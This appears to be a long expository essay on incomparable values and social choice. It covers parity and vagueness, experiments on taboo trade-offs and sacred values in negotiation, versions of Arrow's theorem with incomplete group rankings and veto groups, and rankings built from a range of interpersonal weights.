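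Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. "More impressive" and "better" may be vague in the same way, so that it is neither true nor false that Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. If the middle churches were simply unranked against Stonehenge, then somewhere on the way down from St Peter's, a church more impressive than Stonehenge would be followed by an almost identical one that isn't. Broome's view avoids this awkward consequence. He also has a technical argument that vagueness leaves no room for real gaps, but it relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more modest point that the small improvement argument can't distinguish real gaps from vagueness.

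Raz accepts the premises and concludes that the careers are incomparable. Chang accepts them too, but thinks that the careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make two such different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Each step back up the series is a small change of this kind, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

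Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove there are no heaps of sand, since one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. If "comparable with Mozart" is as vague as "heap", many small steps can add up to a difference that no single step makes. Piggins and Salles note that Chang denies the phrase is vague but admits that her case isn't decisive.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity is easier to apply to groups. On his definition, one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either. Two people can then rank the options in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

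These accounts have different implications for someone choosing between two careers. If she just doesn't know which is better, she could choose wrongly and has reason to find out more. If "better" is vague, there may be nothing left to find out, and there may be no definite answer about which choice she can justify. If the careers are on a par, she is free to choose either.

If the options are incomparable, philosophers disagree about what she may do. Amartya Sen's maximisation rule permits any option as long as no available option is better, so she may again take either. Raz agrees, because she has good reasons for both. Chang thinks only a positive comparison can justify a choice, and incomparable options have no such comparison between them.

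In the five-option example, Sen's rule permits P, Q and R under the Pareto ranking. A rule that required the group's choice to be at least as good as every other option would permit none of the five, so it can't help a group that has to choose. Sen's rule is more practical, although critics object that someone who follows it could swap careers several times and end up with a worse version of her original career.

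### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

Many economists would say that even people who refuse to put values on one scale implicitly do it whenever they choose between them. If a government pays for one safety measure and turns down another, its decisions imply a price for saving a life, even if ministers say life is priceless.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that nobody can spend everything on forests, or on saving lives, or on protecting rights. People who say they would never trade life for money will still take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a large cheque. Absolute claims also break the usual methods of measurement, because if one person in a survey puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says.

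A choice between two values usually reveals a limit on the exchange rate between them rather than the exact rate. Suppose a council pays £1 million for a road barrier that should save one life, and refuses to pay £20 million for another that should also save one. If the council has a price for a life, it lies between those figures. The decisions don't show that the council has an exact price, and it may have no view about whether to pay £8 million for a barrier that should save one life.

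Some choices are inconsistent with any fixed rate of exchange. A mediator in the five-option example might choose Q over both P and R, although no set of weights puts Q first. A defender of a common scale can reasonably reply that the rate changes with how much each agent already has, but then the claim is only that some utility function fits the mediator's choices.

Even this weaker claim can be circular. Someone who picks the clarinet may prefer it, be indifferent, or have no ranking and just need to pick something. Standard revealed-preference theory, which infers preferences from choices, doesn't allow for the last possibility. As Wang says, it assumes completeness from the start, so being able to describe their choice in its terms isn't evidence that their preferences are complete.

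Suppose she picks music over law on Monday, then law over a slightly better musical career on Tuesday. No fixed complete ranking allows both choices, but they make sense if the two careers are unranked. If defenders of a complete ranking reply that her tastes must have changed overnight, they can explain any sequence of choices in the same way, and no behaviour could count against their theory.

The rate at which someone trades one value for another can also differ from the rate she would defend. Baron and Leshner note that people who discover they have violated one of their values may regret what they did and keep the value. A driver who speeds on the way to work accepts a small risk to pedestrians to save a few minutes, but it would be odd for the city to use her driving to decide how much to spend on crossings.

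### One person's values and several people's interests

Piggins and Salles compare the hiring decision with an example of Sen's that has the same structure, with two people in place of teaching and research. A planner must rank two situations, X and Y. Person i is better off in X, and person j is better off in Y. If i gains a great deal from X and j loses very little, the planner can reasonably rank X higher. If the gain and the loss are similar, the planner may be as stuck as the department was.

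The moral position is different, because someone who gives up her evenings to practise the clarinet gets the benefit herself, whereas when the planner chooses X, j bears the loss and i gets the benefit. Philosophers call this difference the separateness of persons, and John Rawls used it to argue that utilitarians wrongly apply to a whole society a method of choice that suits one person. The point doesn't rule out every policy that makes somebody worse off, since that would rule out taxes. But the planner owes j a justification, while the department doesn't owe one to teaching when it hires a researcher.

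j can also consent. j might accept a loss in exchange for something else, or as the price of a rule that will help j on other occasions. A value can't accept or refuse anything.

Chang thinks that when a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice between careers that are on a par, she can commit herself to one, such as music, and so give herself a new reason to stick with it. But one person can't give another a reason to accept an option by becoming more committed to it.

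Finally, j may gain by exaggerating. If the planner gives way to people who say that no compensation would be enough, j has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true. People who call a value sacred may therefore be describing what they care about or trying to get a better deal.

### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Raz thinks that refusing to compare something can be part of valuing it. He imagines a person being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is because refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that anyone who took the money was acting irrationally. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person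 has joined.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react to what they call taboo trade-offs, which set something a community treats as sacred against money or another ordinary good. Between 1991 and 1994, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups, 90 of whom they could classify as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five routine trades, such as paying a house cleaner, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan.

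On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine trades and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either, though there were only 12 of them. Reading about taboo trades also made mainstream students more willing to volunteer for a campaign against selling adoption rights. Liberals' willingness averaged 5.68 if they had read about the trades first and 4.35 if they hadn't, and conservatives' averaged 5.46 and 4.48.

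In a second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital manager. In half of the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 if he quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.43 if he made the same choice after long thought. In the other four versions, he had one liver for two dying boys, and long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

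Participants' reactions seem more like giving lives strict priority over money, or following a rule against weighing the two, than finding them unranked. Participants seem to have thought that the answer was obvious and that a decent person would have seen it at once. If they had thought there was no answer, they should have sympathised with a manager who hesitated. The results therefore don't show that people find lives and money unranked, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that the two have no common measure. The libertarians' reactions also suggest that what counts as taboo depends on the community as well as on the goods.

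In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about compromises in their dispute over land, Jerusalem and the return of refugees. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises, but some were absolutists, who said that no benefit to their people could ever justify giving way. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

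Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set for settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession was largely symbolic, because Israel would take in no refugees under any version.

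Among settlers and students who weren't absolutists, extra benefits reduced hostility to the deal, as an economist would expect. But absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even when the extra benefit was a life free from the threat of war.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter of what they were under the basic deal. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so confidence can't explain the change. But the deals were imaginary, and participants who were less hostile to a deal didn't necessarily accept it.

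The backfire effect is a problem for anyone who values a deal by adding up its parts, because if money has a positive weight, adding money can't make a deal worse. A defender of utility functions can reply that giving up land for peace and selling it for cash are different outcomes, and can assign the sale a lower utility. But the analyst then has to know how people see the whole deal before assigning it a utility, and can't work this out from separate values for land, money and peace. The symbolic concessions worked, which suggests that absolutists do weigh some losses against others, as long as both sides give up something sacred.

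Later studies in Indonesia and Iran, described in Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, found similar effects. Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred were angrier about a deal, and supported it less, when it included money. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reports that Palestinians who treated the issues as sacred were also less open to social influence. Atran took part in much of this later work, so it extends the original findings more than it checks them independently.

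### Sacred values and bargaining positions

Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview in which Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that Israel should first apologise for 1948, and that talks about the right of return could follow. Hamad may have meant it, but a spokesman also has a reason to ask for an apology before negotiations start. Survey participants had much less to gain from bluffing, but they also lost nothing by refusing a hypothetical billion dollars.

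Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, studied what happens when refusing a deal can leave people worse off. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs, with one playing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that held the forest sacred. Some wrote beforehand about the principles at stake, and the rest wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. If a pair failed to agree, the dispute went to court, and each side had been told either that it would probably win or that it would probably lose.

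When both sides expected to win in court, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the others, a difference of only about four pairs. When both expected to lose, the figures were 0% and 8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such values "pseudo-sacred" because negotiators stood by them only when they expected to do well without a deal.

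This is good evidence that the alternatives to a deal affect how firmly people hold out, but weaker evidence that they don't mean what they say. If the tribe lost in court, the company could cut down every grove. A negotiator who gave up one grove to save three may have been protecting the sacred land as well as she could. The students were also playing roles in a class exercise, and Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* suggests that real negotiators would probably hold firmer.

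Baron and Leshner tested whether people keep their absolute claims after thinking about them. They read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and asked whether each could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, the students ruled out 57% of the actions. When asked for counterexamples, they could think of one about half the time, but they changed only 10% of their absolute answers.

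Other experiments by Baron and Leshner found that people were less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely. In one example, retold by Tenbrunsel and colleagues, people found a genetically engineered wheat more acceptable if the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than if it was 1 in 10. Someone who put preventing that harm above every benefit would reject the wheat however unlikely the harm was. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, also reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things.

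*Protected Values* (1997) proposes that absolute values are rules about what a person may do, rather than very large values placed on outcomes. This would explain why some people who want to protect forests think they shouldn't buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase wouldn't affect any trees. It also fits the peace deals, where money may have turned a painful concession into a sale. If a rule forbids selling something, a higher offer doesn't help, but the parties may still be able to agree on what counts as selling it.

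## What happens to Arrow's theorem when a group may leave options unranked

Even when every member of a group has a complete ranking, the group may not have one. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara rank three options from best to worst. Ann's ranking is x, y, z; Bob's is y, z, x; and Cara's is z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

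In a cycle, the result depends on the order of the votes. If the three voters first compare x with y and y with z, and then compare the two winners, x wins. If they first compare x with z and y with z, the final vote is between z and y, and y wins.

### Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could turn members' rankings into a group ranking without trouble of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

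- The procedure works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings that the members might have. With three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
- The group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- The procedure follows the Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which has nothing to do with the independence condition for lotteries.
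- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever anyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are at least two people and three options. Majority voting meets all of them except the second. Giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved that any procedure that meets the remaining conditions produces, for some combination of rankings, a cycle through every available option, though some steps may be ties.

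The first condition makes sense for a group that must choose a procedure before it knows what people will want. If the group can rule out some combinations of preferences in advance, the theorem may not apply. Suppose three bears each have a favourite temperature for their porridge and like it less the further it is from that temperature. Majority voting then always produces a ranking, as it does for any odd number of voters whose preferences follow this pattern.

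The same condition is harder to defend when the rankings come from one person's values rather than from different people. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that a moral value, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. Someone weighing equality against freedom doesn't need a method that would still work if equality favoured the opposite policies. Arrow's theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle for a group of people than for someone with several values.

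Arrow first defended the second condition by saying that a group's choices should be rational. The economist James Buchanan objected that this treats a group as if it were a person. Arrow then argued that a transitive ranking stops the outcome from depending on the order in which the group considers the options. This is a good argument against cycles, but it doesn't show that the ranking has to be complete. If the group's strict preferences are transitive and it keeps every option that has nothing ranked above it, it ends up with the same options whatever order it considers them in.

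### A ranking with gaps

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept all of Arrow's other conditions, including transitivity, but let the group leave options unranked. Arrow's dictator then gives way to a veto group, which has two powers:

- If all its members prefer x to y, the group as a whole ranks x above y, whatever everyone else thinks.
- If any member prefers x to y, the group does not rank y at least as high as x.

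So if two members of the veto group have opposite preferences about a pair of options, the pair stays unranked. The veto group can have a single member, who is then a dictator, or it can include everyone.

For the two agents and five options discussed earlier, there are only three possible veto groups. If agent 1 is the only member, the ranking is P, Q, S, D, R. If agent 2 is the only member, the ranking is R, Q, S, D, P. If both are members, the result is the Pareto ranking, which leaves P and R unranked against every other option. So no procedure that meets these conditions can rank the compromise, Q, above both P and R.

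If Ann, Bob and Cara all belong to the veto group, the Condorcet cycle disappears. The group doesn't rank x above y, because Bob disagrees, and it doesn't rank y above x, because Ann and Cara disagree. Members also disagree about the other two pairs, so the group leaves all three options unranked and can't rule any of them out.

### Why the veto group exists

The proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. The coalition of everybody is decisive by the Pareto principle. The main step is to show that if coalitions A and B are decisive, the coalition of people who belong to both is decisive too.

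Suppose people rank x, y and z like this:

| Who | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Members of both A and B | x, y, z |
| Members of A only | z, x, y |
| Members of B only | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, y, x |

Everyone in A prefers x to y, so the group ranks x above y. Everyone in B prefers y to z, so the group ranks y above z. By transitivity, it ranks x above z. The members of both coalitions prefer x to z, but everyone else prefers z to x, so the group has followed the shared members' preference over everyone else's. At least one person must belong to both coalitions, because otherwise everyone would prefer z to x and the group's ranking would violate the Pareto principle.

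So far the overlap has won only one pair, x over z, and only when everyone else opposed it. To extend its power to x and y, suppose its members rank x, z, y, while everyone else puts z first and ranks x and y in any order. The group ranks x above z because of the earlier result, and z above y because everyone does, so it ranks x above y. By independence, that ranking depends only on how people rank x and y. Since the people outside the overlap could rank those two in any order, the overlap decides the pair by itself. Further steps of the same kind cover every other pair.

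If the number of people is finite, the people who belong to every decisive coalition form the smallest decisive coalition. This coalition is the veto group.

To see why each member of the coalition has a veto, suppose that Ann is a member and prefers x to y, but the group ranks y at least as high as x. Place z between x and y in Ann's ranking, below both in the other members' rankings, and above both in the rankings of people outside the coalition. Every member prefers x to z, so the group ranks x above z, and therefore y above z. But Ann and all the outsiders prefer z to y. The group has agreed with the other members against everyone else, so those members form a smaller decisive coalition. If there are no other members, the group has ranked y above z even though everyone prefers z. Both results are impossible, so the group can't rank y at least as high as x.

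This argument doesn't assume that the group's ranking is complete. If we require it to be, the group must rank x above y, because no other possibility is left. Ann then gets her way on every pair where she has a preference, so the smallest decisive coalition is Ann alone. If the ranking may have gaps, the group can leave x and y unranked instead, and the smallest decisive coalition can include Bob and everybody else.

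### Ties instead of gaps

Allan Gibbard had already found a similar result by keeping completeness but requiring only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive. The group may rank x equal to y and y equal to z, and still rank x above z. He wrote the paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, in 1969–70, but it didn't appear in a journal until 2014.

In the last step of the proof, we can then no longer infer "y is better than z" from "y is at least as good as x, and x is better than z", because x and y might be tied. Ann can stop the group from ranking y above x but can't prevent a tie. Since the ranking is complete, two options are tied whenever members of the veto group have opposite preferences between them.

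Each theorem leaves only one rule if we add two slightly stronger conditions. The first is that the procedure ignores who holds which ranking, so everyone has to be in the veto group. The second is that the group ranks x above y whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone finds x better. Amartya Sen showed that with completeness and transitive strict preferences, these conditions leave only the Pareto extension rule, which treats every disagreement as a tie. Weymark showed that with full transitivity but no completeness, they leave only the strong Pareto rule, which ranks x at least as high as y exactly when everybody does.

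Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare the Pareto extension rule and the strong Pareto rule on an example with three people, whose rankings are x, y, z; y, x, z; and x, z, y. All three prefer x to z, so both rules rank x above z. The three people disagree about the other two pairs, which the Pareto extension rule treats as ties and the strong Pareto rule leaves unranked.

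Duddy and Piggins find Weymark's approach more attractive because transitivity seems easier to defend than completeness. The five-option example supports their view because the Pareto extension rule would make P tie with both S and D, even though both agents prefer S to D.

For a single choice, the difference may not matter. Weymark notes that if no individual is indifferent between any two options, the same veto group leaves the same options undominated under either approach. In the five-option example, the undominated options are P, Q and R.

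Neither approach avoids the main problem with vetoes, which is that a small veto group can ignore everyone else and a large one will rarely agree. Gibbard called his system a liberum veto oligarchy, after the rule that let a single deputy block legislation in the old Polish parliament, and described it as "a terrible way to govern a large group" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins). If people ranked options at random, two veto holders would agree on about half of all pairs, five on about one pair in 16, and ten on about one in 512. Real groups agree more often than this, but adding members can never increase the number of pairs they agree on.

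### How few gaps are too many?

A group might accept some gaps in its ranking but still want a guarantee that it will always rank at least one pair of options. *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2018) shows that this guarantee requires a dictator. The result follows from Weymark's theorem, because if the veto group had more than one member, two of them might have exactly opposite rankings, which would leave every pair unranked. The veto group must therefore have only one member, who is the dictator.

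The problem remains when individuals have gaps in their own rankings. Endriss and Grandi (2016) proved in *Graph Aggregation* that any rule that satisfies Arrow-style conditions then picks a fixed set of people and ranks x at least as high as y exactly when all of them do. A member of that set who can't compare x and y therefore blocks a ranking, just as one who disagrees with the others does.

Endriss and Grandi also give a short proof of a 1991 theorem by Doyle and Wellman, who were studying how an intelligent computer program could combine conflicting rules of thumb. For example, Richard Nixon was probably a pacifist by one rule, because he was a Quaker, and probably not by another, because he was a Republican. Doyle and Wellman required the combined ranking to compare any two conclusions that at least one of the rules compared, and this requirement also produces a dictator.

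Arrow's theorem can still force a dictator on a group that doesn't have to rank every pair of options, if the group treats unranked pairs like ties. In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) replace completeness and transitivity with a weaker condition: if x is not above y, and y is not above z, then x is not above z. If we count x as at least as good as y whenever the group doesn't rank y above x, every unranked pair becomes a tie. The condition makes the resulting ranking transitive, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

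The Pareto ranking of the five options violates this condition because S is not above P and P is not above D, but S is above D. The small-improvement test uses the same pattern. A group therefore avoids a dictator only if at least some of the pairs it leaves unranked behave differently from ties.

Dropping the Pareto principle doesn't solve the problem either. Holliday and Kelley report that Murakami and Wilson studied complete and transitive rankings without it, requiring only that, for any two options, some combination of individual preferences would lead the group to rank the first above the second. The group then has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, whose preferences it always reverses.

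Letting the ranking have gaps as well adds one more possibility, in which the group leaves two options unranked whenever everyone agrees about them. One such rule follows Bob's preference between two options if Ann is indifferent, and otherwise leaves them unranked. When everybody prefers x to y, Ann isn't indifferent, so the rule leaves them unranked, which nobody would want. If we again require the group to rank at least one pair, only dictators and inverse dictators remain.

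### Choosing without a full ranking

Like a single person, a group often needs to make a choice but doesn't need a full ranking. A finite quasi-ordering always has at least one option with nothing ranked above it, so the group can choose even when its ranking is incomplete.

Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, studied procedures that return a set of winners instead of a ranking. They required that if everyone has the same single favourite, it must be the only winner. They also required the procedure to be monotonic, which means roughly that a winner stays a winner as long as it doesn't fall relative to any other option in anyone's ranking.

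They proved that with at least two people and three options, there must be a "weak dictator", someone who always has at least one of their top options among the winners. Everyone can be a weak dictator at once, so this is less bad than it sounds. For example, a procedure could return every option that is somebody's favourite. It would return all three options in the Condorcet cycle, and P and R but not Q in the five-option example.

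A difficulty arises when the group must pick one of the winners. An older theorem by Muller and Satterthwaite shows that if people have complete rankings without ties, and the procedure always returns a single winner, the same two conditions require an ordinary dictator. Asking for a choice instead of a ranking therefore postpones the problem unless the group has another way to pick from the set.

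One can reasonably reject the monotonicity condition, which plays much of the role that independence plays in Arrow's theorem. Suppose nine people vote for their favourites, and x gets four votes, y three and z two. The two supporters of z, who both put x last, then decide that they like y better than z. Now y wins by five votes to four. Nobody has changed their mind about x, but x has lost, so ordinary plurality voting violates the condition.

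Pini and colleagues also showed that a procedure must have a weak dictator if it gives people no reason to misreport their preferences and every option can be the only winner for some set of preferences. The result depends on how people compare sets of winners. Suppose Ann can't rank b and c. Pini and colleagues count it as manipulation if misreporting her preferences changes the winners from c alone to both b and c, but not if it changes them from both to c alone.

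### Degrees of preference

Under the strong Pareto rule, one objector among a thousand people has the same effect as five hundred. Duddy and Piggins propose that "the group prefers x to y" could be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Their proportional rule sets this degree to roughly the share of people who prefer x to y, so with one objector in a thousand it is 0.999. Any individual can keep the degree below 1 but cannot bring it down to 0 alone. Duddy and Piggins call this a weak veto and see nothing troubling in everyone having one.

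Whether the rule is consistent depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees of preference. In the Condorcet cycle, the group prefers x to y to degree 2/3, y to z to degree 2/3, and x to z to degree 1/3. The rule fails if transitivity requires the third degree to be at least as high as the lower of the first two, which is 2/3. It also fails if the third degree must be at least their product, which is 4/9.

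But suppose the last figure only has to be at least the sum of the other two minus 1, which here is 1/3. The proportional rule always meets this condition. If two-thirds of people prefer x to y and two-thirds prefer y to z, at least one-third must hold both preferences, and those people also prefer x to z.

Duddy and Piggins prove that a veto group exists in every case. If two degrees above 0 always combine to give a degree above 0, as they do when we take the lower one or multiply them, each member has a full veto. If two degrees above 0 can combine to give 0, as 1/2 and 1/2 do when we add them and subtract 1, the veto can be weak.

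This describes a divided group better than a plain gap does, but it doesn't tell the group what to choose. In the Condorcet cycle, x over y, y over z and z over x all have degree 2/3. If the group acts on any degree above 0.6, the cycle comes back, and if it requires more than 2/3, it has no ranking. Holliday and Kelley note that, in general, a threshold prevents cycles only if it rises with the number of options. With five options, more than 80% of those who have a preference must agree, and with ten options, more than 90%.

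### Giving up independence

Holliday and Kelley argue that independence is the condition to weaken. They compare the Condorcet cycle with an easier case in which Ann and Cara rank x, y, z and Bob ranks y, x, z. It seems reasonable for the group to rank x above y in the easier case. Each person ranks x and y in the same order in the cycle as in the easier case, so independence would require the group to rank x above y in the cycle too.

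But the cycle is symmetrical, so a rule that treats all people alike and all options alike can rank x above y there only if it also ranks y above z and z above x. To avoid this circular ranking, the rule can't rank x above y in the cycle, and by independence it can't do so in the easier case either.

Their solution separates the advantage one option has over another from how large that advantage must be for the group to rank the option higher. The advantage depends only on how people rank those two options, as independence requires, but the standard it must meet may depend on their other preferences. Similarly, whether someone counts as tall depends on who else is in the room.

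One rule of this kind, Split Cycle, discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. If x beats y by five votes, y beats z by three, and z beats x by one, the rule discards z's win over x, leaving x as the only unbeaten option. Nobody has a veto. But the group ranks x above y and y above z without ranking x above z, so its ranking isn't transitive.

A stricter rule restores transitivity by ranking x above y only if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x in a majority vote also beats y. In the easier case it ranks x above y above z, overruling Bob, but in the five-three-one cycle it leaves all three options unranked. The rule still produces a quasi-ordering for the group, respects unanimity and gives nobody a veto, which no rule that satisfies independence can do.

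Arrow defended independence by saying that we can't observe people's preferences about options that aren't available. Gerry Mackie replied that independence also excludes preferences about options that are available. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence would have made voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

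The risk of manipulation is a stronger argument. Suppose three people rank four candidates using the Borda count, which gives four points for first place, three for second and so on. One voter's ranking is A, B, C, D, and the other two have B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B's score falls to 9 and A wins. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he had designed the method for honest people.

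Rules based on majorities can't settle a disagreement between two agents, because every disputed vote is one against one. In the five-option example, both Split Cycle and the stricter rule return only the Pareto ranking. The Borda count puts Q first, but, as shown earlier, only because of S and D.

Marc Fleurbaey's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, gives a group of two people a better reason to look beyond the pair of options they are comparing. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and they are deciding whether Bob should give Ann one of each. Ann will always favor this and Bob will always oppose it, so under independence the answer can't depend on anything else about their tastes.

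But suppose Ann and Bob would be equally happy with either basket as things stand. The present division is then free of envy, and the transfer would leave Bob with the basket they both consider worse. If they would instead be equally happy with either basket after the transfer, Ann has the worse basket now. A group that cares about envy would refuse the transfer in the first case and approve it in the second. To tell the cases apart, it has to know how Ann and Bob would feel about swapping baskets, even if nobody is proposing a swap. This comparison requires each person to have a separate share, so it works for fruit but not for two towns that have to live with the same river level.

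## Ranking options by a range of weights

The procedures in Arrow's theorem, and in Weymark's version of it, use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Their results can't reflect that one person stands to gain a great deal and another to lose very little.

Sen (1999) gives the burning of Rome as an example. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even though nobody can compare their utilities exactly. Suppose Nero gained 100 units and half a million other people lost one unit each. The fire would then be an improvement only if one of Nero's units counted for more than 5,000 of anybody else's. We can reject a rate that high without knowing the right one.

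Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed a method for cases where we can sometimes compare one person's gains with another's losses. Economists had mostly assumed that such comparisons are either always possible or never possible. Sen's method uses a range of weights instead of a single set, and ranks one option above another only if every set of weights in the range supports that ranking.

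Arrow's theorem still applies even if we measure how strongly each person feels. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that showing the strength of a preference takes at least three options, because we can only compare one difference in a person's utility with another. Independence of irrelevant alternatives restricts the group to two options at a time. With only two, we can always rescale someone's utilities so that the worse option gets 0 and the better one gets 1, which leaves only their order. If the group can also compare one person's gain with another's loss, weighted sums meet all of Arrow's conditions.

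### The five options again

In the five-option example, let k be agent 1's weight divided by agent 2's. Each option's score is k times agent 1's utility plus agent 2's utility. P scores 10k and Q scores 4k + 4, so P ranks above Q when 6k > 4, or k > 2/3. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

| Comparison | Values of k for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Q above S, and S above D | all positive values |
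| P above D | above 1/4 |
| P above S | above 3/7 |
| P above Q | above 2/3 |
| P above R | above 1 |
| R above Q | below 3/2 |
| R above S | below 7/3 |
| R above D | below 4 |

Suppose a mediator is sure that neither agent's unit counts for more than twice the other's, so that k lies between 1/2 and 2. P and R then both rank above S and D. In going from S to P, agent 2 loses three units and agent 1 gains seven, so P ranks above S even if agent 2's units count double. Under the Pareto principle, agent 2's loss alone would have prevented that ranking.

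If the mediator can narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.4, P and R also rank above Q. They stay unranked against each other as long as the range includes values on both sides of 1.

| Admissible values of k | Pairs ranked, out of ten | Options with nothing ranked above them |
|---|---|---|
| All positive values (the Pareto ranking) | 3 | P, Q, R |
| 1/3 to 3 | 5 | P, Q, R |
| 1/2 to 2 | 7 | P, Q, R |
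| 0.7 to 1.4 | 9 | P, R |
| Exactly 1 | 10 | P and R, tied |

The rankings are nested, because anything that holds for every k in a range also holds for every k in a smaller range inside it. Narrowing the range can make it possible to rank options that were previously unranked, but it never reverses a comparison. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, constructed such a nested sequence and showed how to find the least degree of interpersonal comparison needed to rank any two given options.

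A group can sometimes get a complete ranking without an exact weight. For example, the order is R, P, Q, S, D for every value of k between 0.7 and 0.9.

Like a single weight, a range depends on the choice of units. Doubling agent 2's numbers would change the range of 1/2 to 2 into a range of 1 to 4.

Narrowing the range of weights can rule out the compromise, Q. With k between 1/2 and 2, Q remains permissible because P beats it only for the higher values and R only for the lower ones. With k between 0.7 and 1.4, P and R both beat Q for every value, so the agents are left with the two options they disagree about most. Q is permissible in the wider range only because Sen's maximisation rule is permissive. A stricter rule that permits only options ranked first for at least one admissible weight would exclude Q whatever the range, since no weights put Q first.

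### Is there an exact weight?

A range for k may mean that k has an exact value nobody knows, or that it has no exact value. Roberts similarly distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those that are meaningful but unavailable.

Even if k has an exact but unknown value, averaging over its possible values doesn't remove the need for an interpersonal comparison. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. Its average is 1.25, which puts P ahead of R by 12.5 to 10. But we could just as well describe the same uncertainty with the inverse ratio, agent 2's weight divided by agent 1's. That ratio is also equally likely to be 1/2 or 2, so its average is also 1.25, which puts R ahead of P by 12.5 to 10. The two calculations differ only in which agent's unit they hold fixed.

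### Sets of utility functions

To apply a range of weights to two agents, we only need to check its ends. As k changes, the difference between two options' scores changes at a constant rate, so an option that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between. For the range from 1/2 to 2, these two functions are enough:

| Utility function | P | Q | R | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's utility counts double | 20 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
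| Agent 2's utility counts double | 10 | 12 | 20 | 9 | 6 |

P is above S in both rows, so the group ranks P above S. P is above Q in the first row and below it in the second, so the group leaves P and Q unranked.

This is a multi-utility representation, which describes a ranking by a set of utility functions. Option x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. The two agents' own utility functions represent the Pareto ranking in this way.

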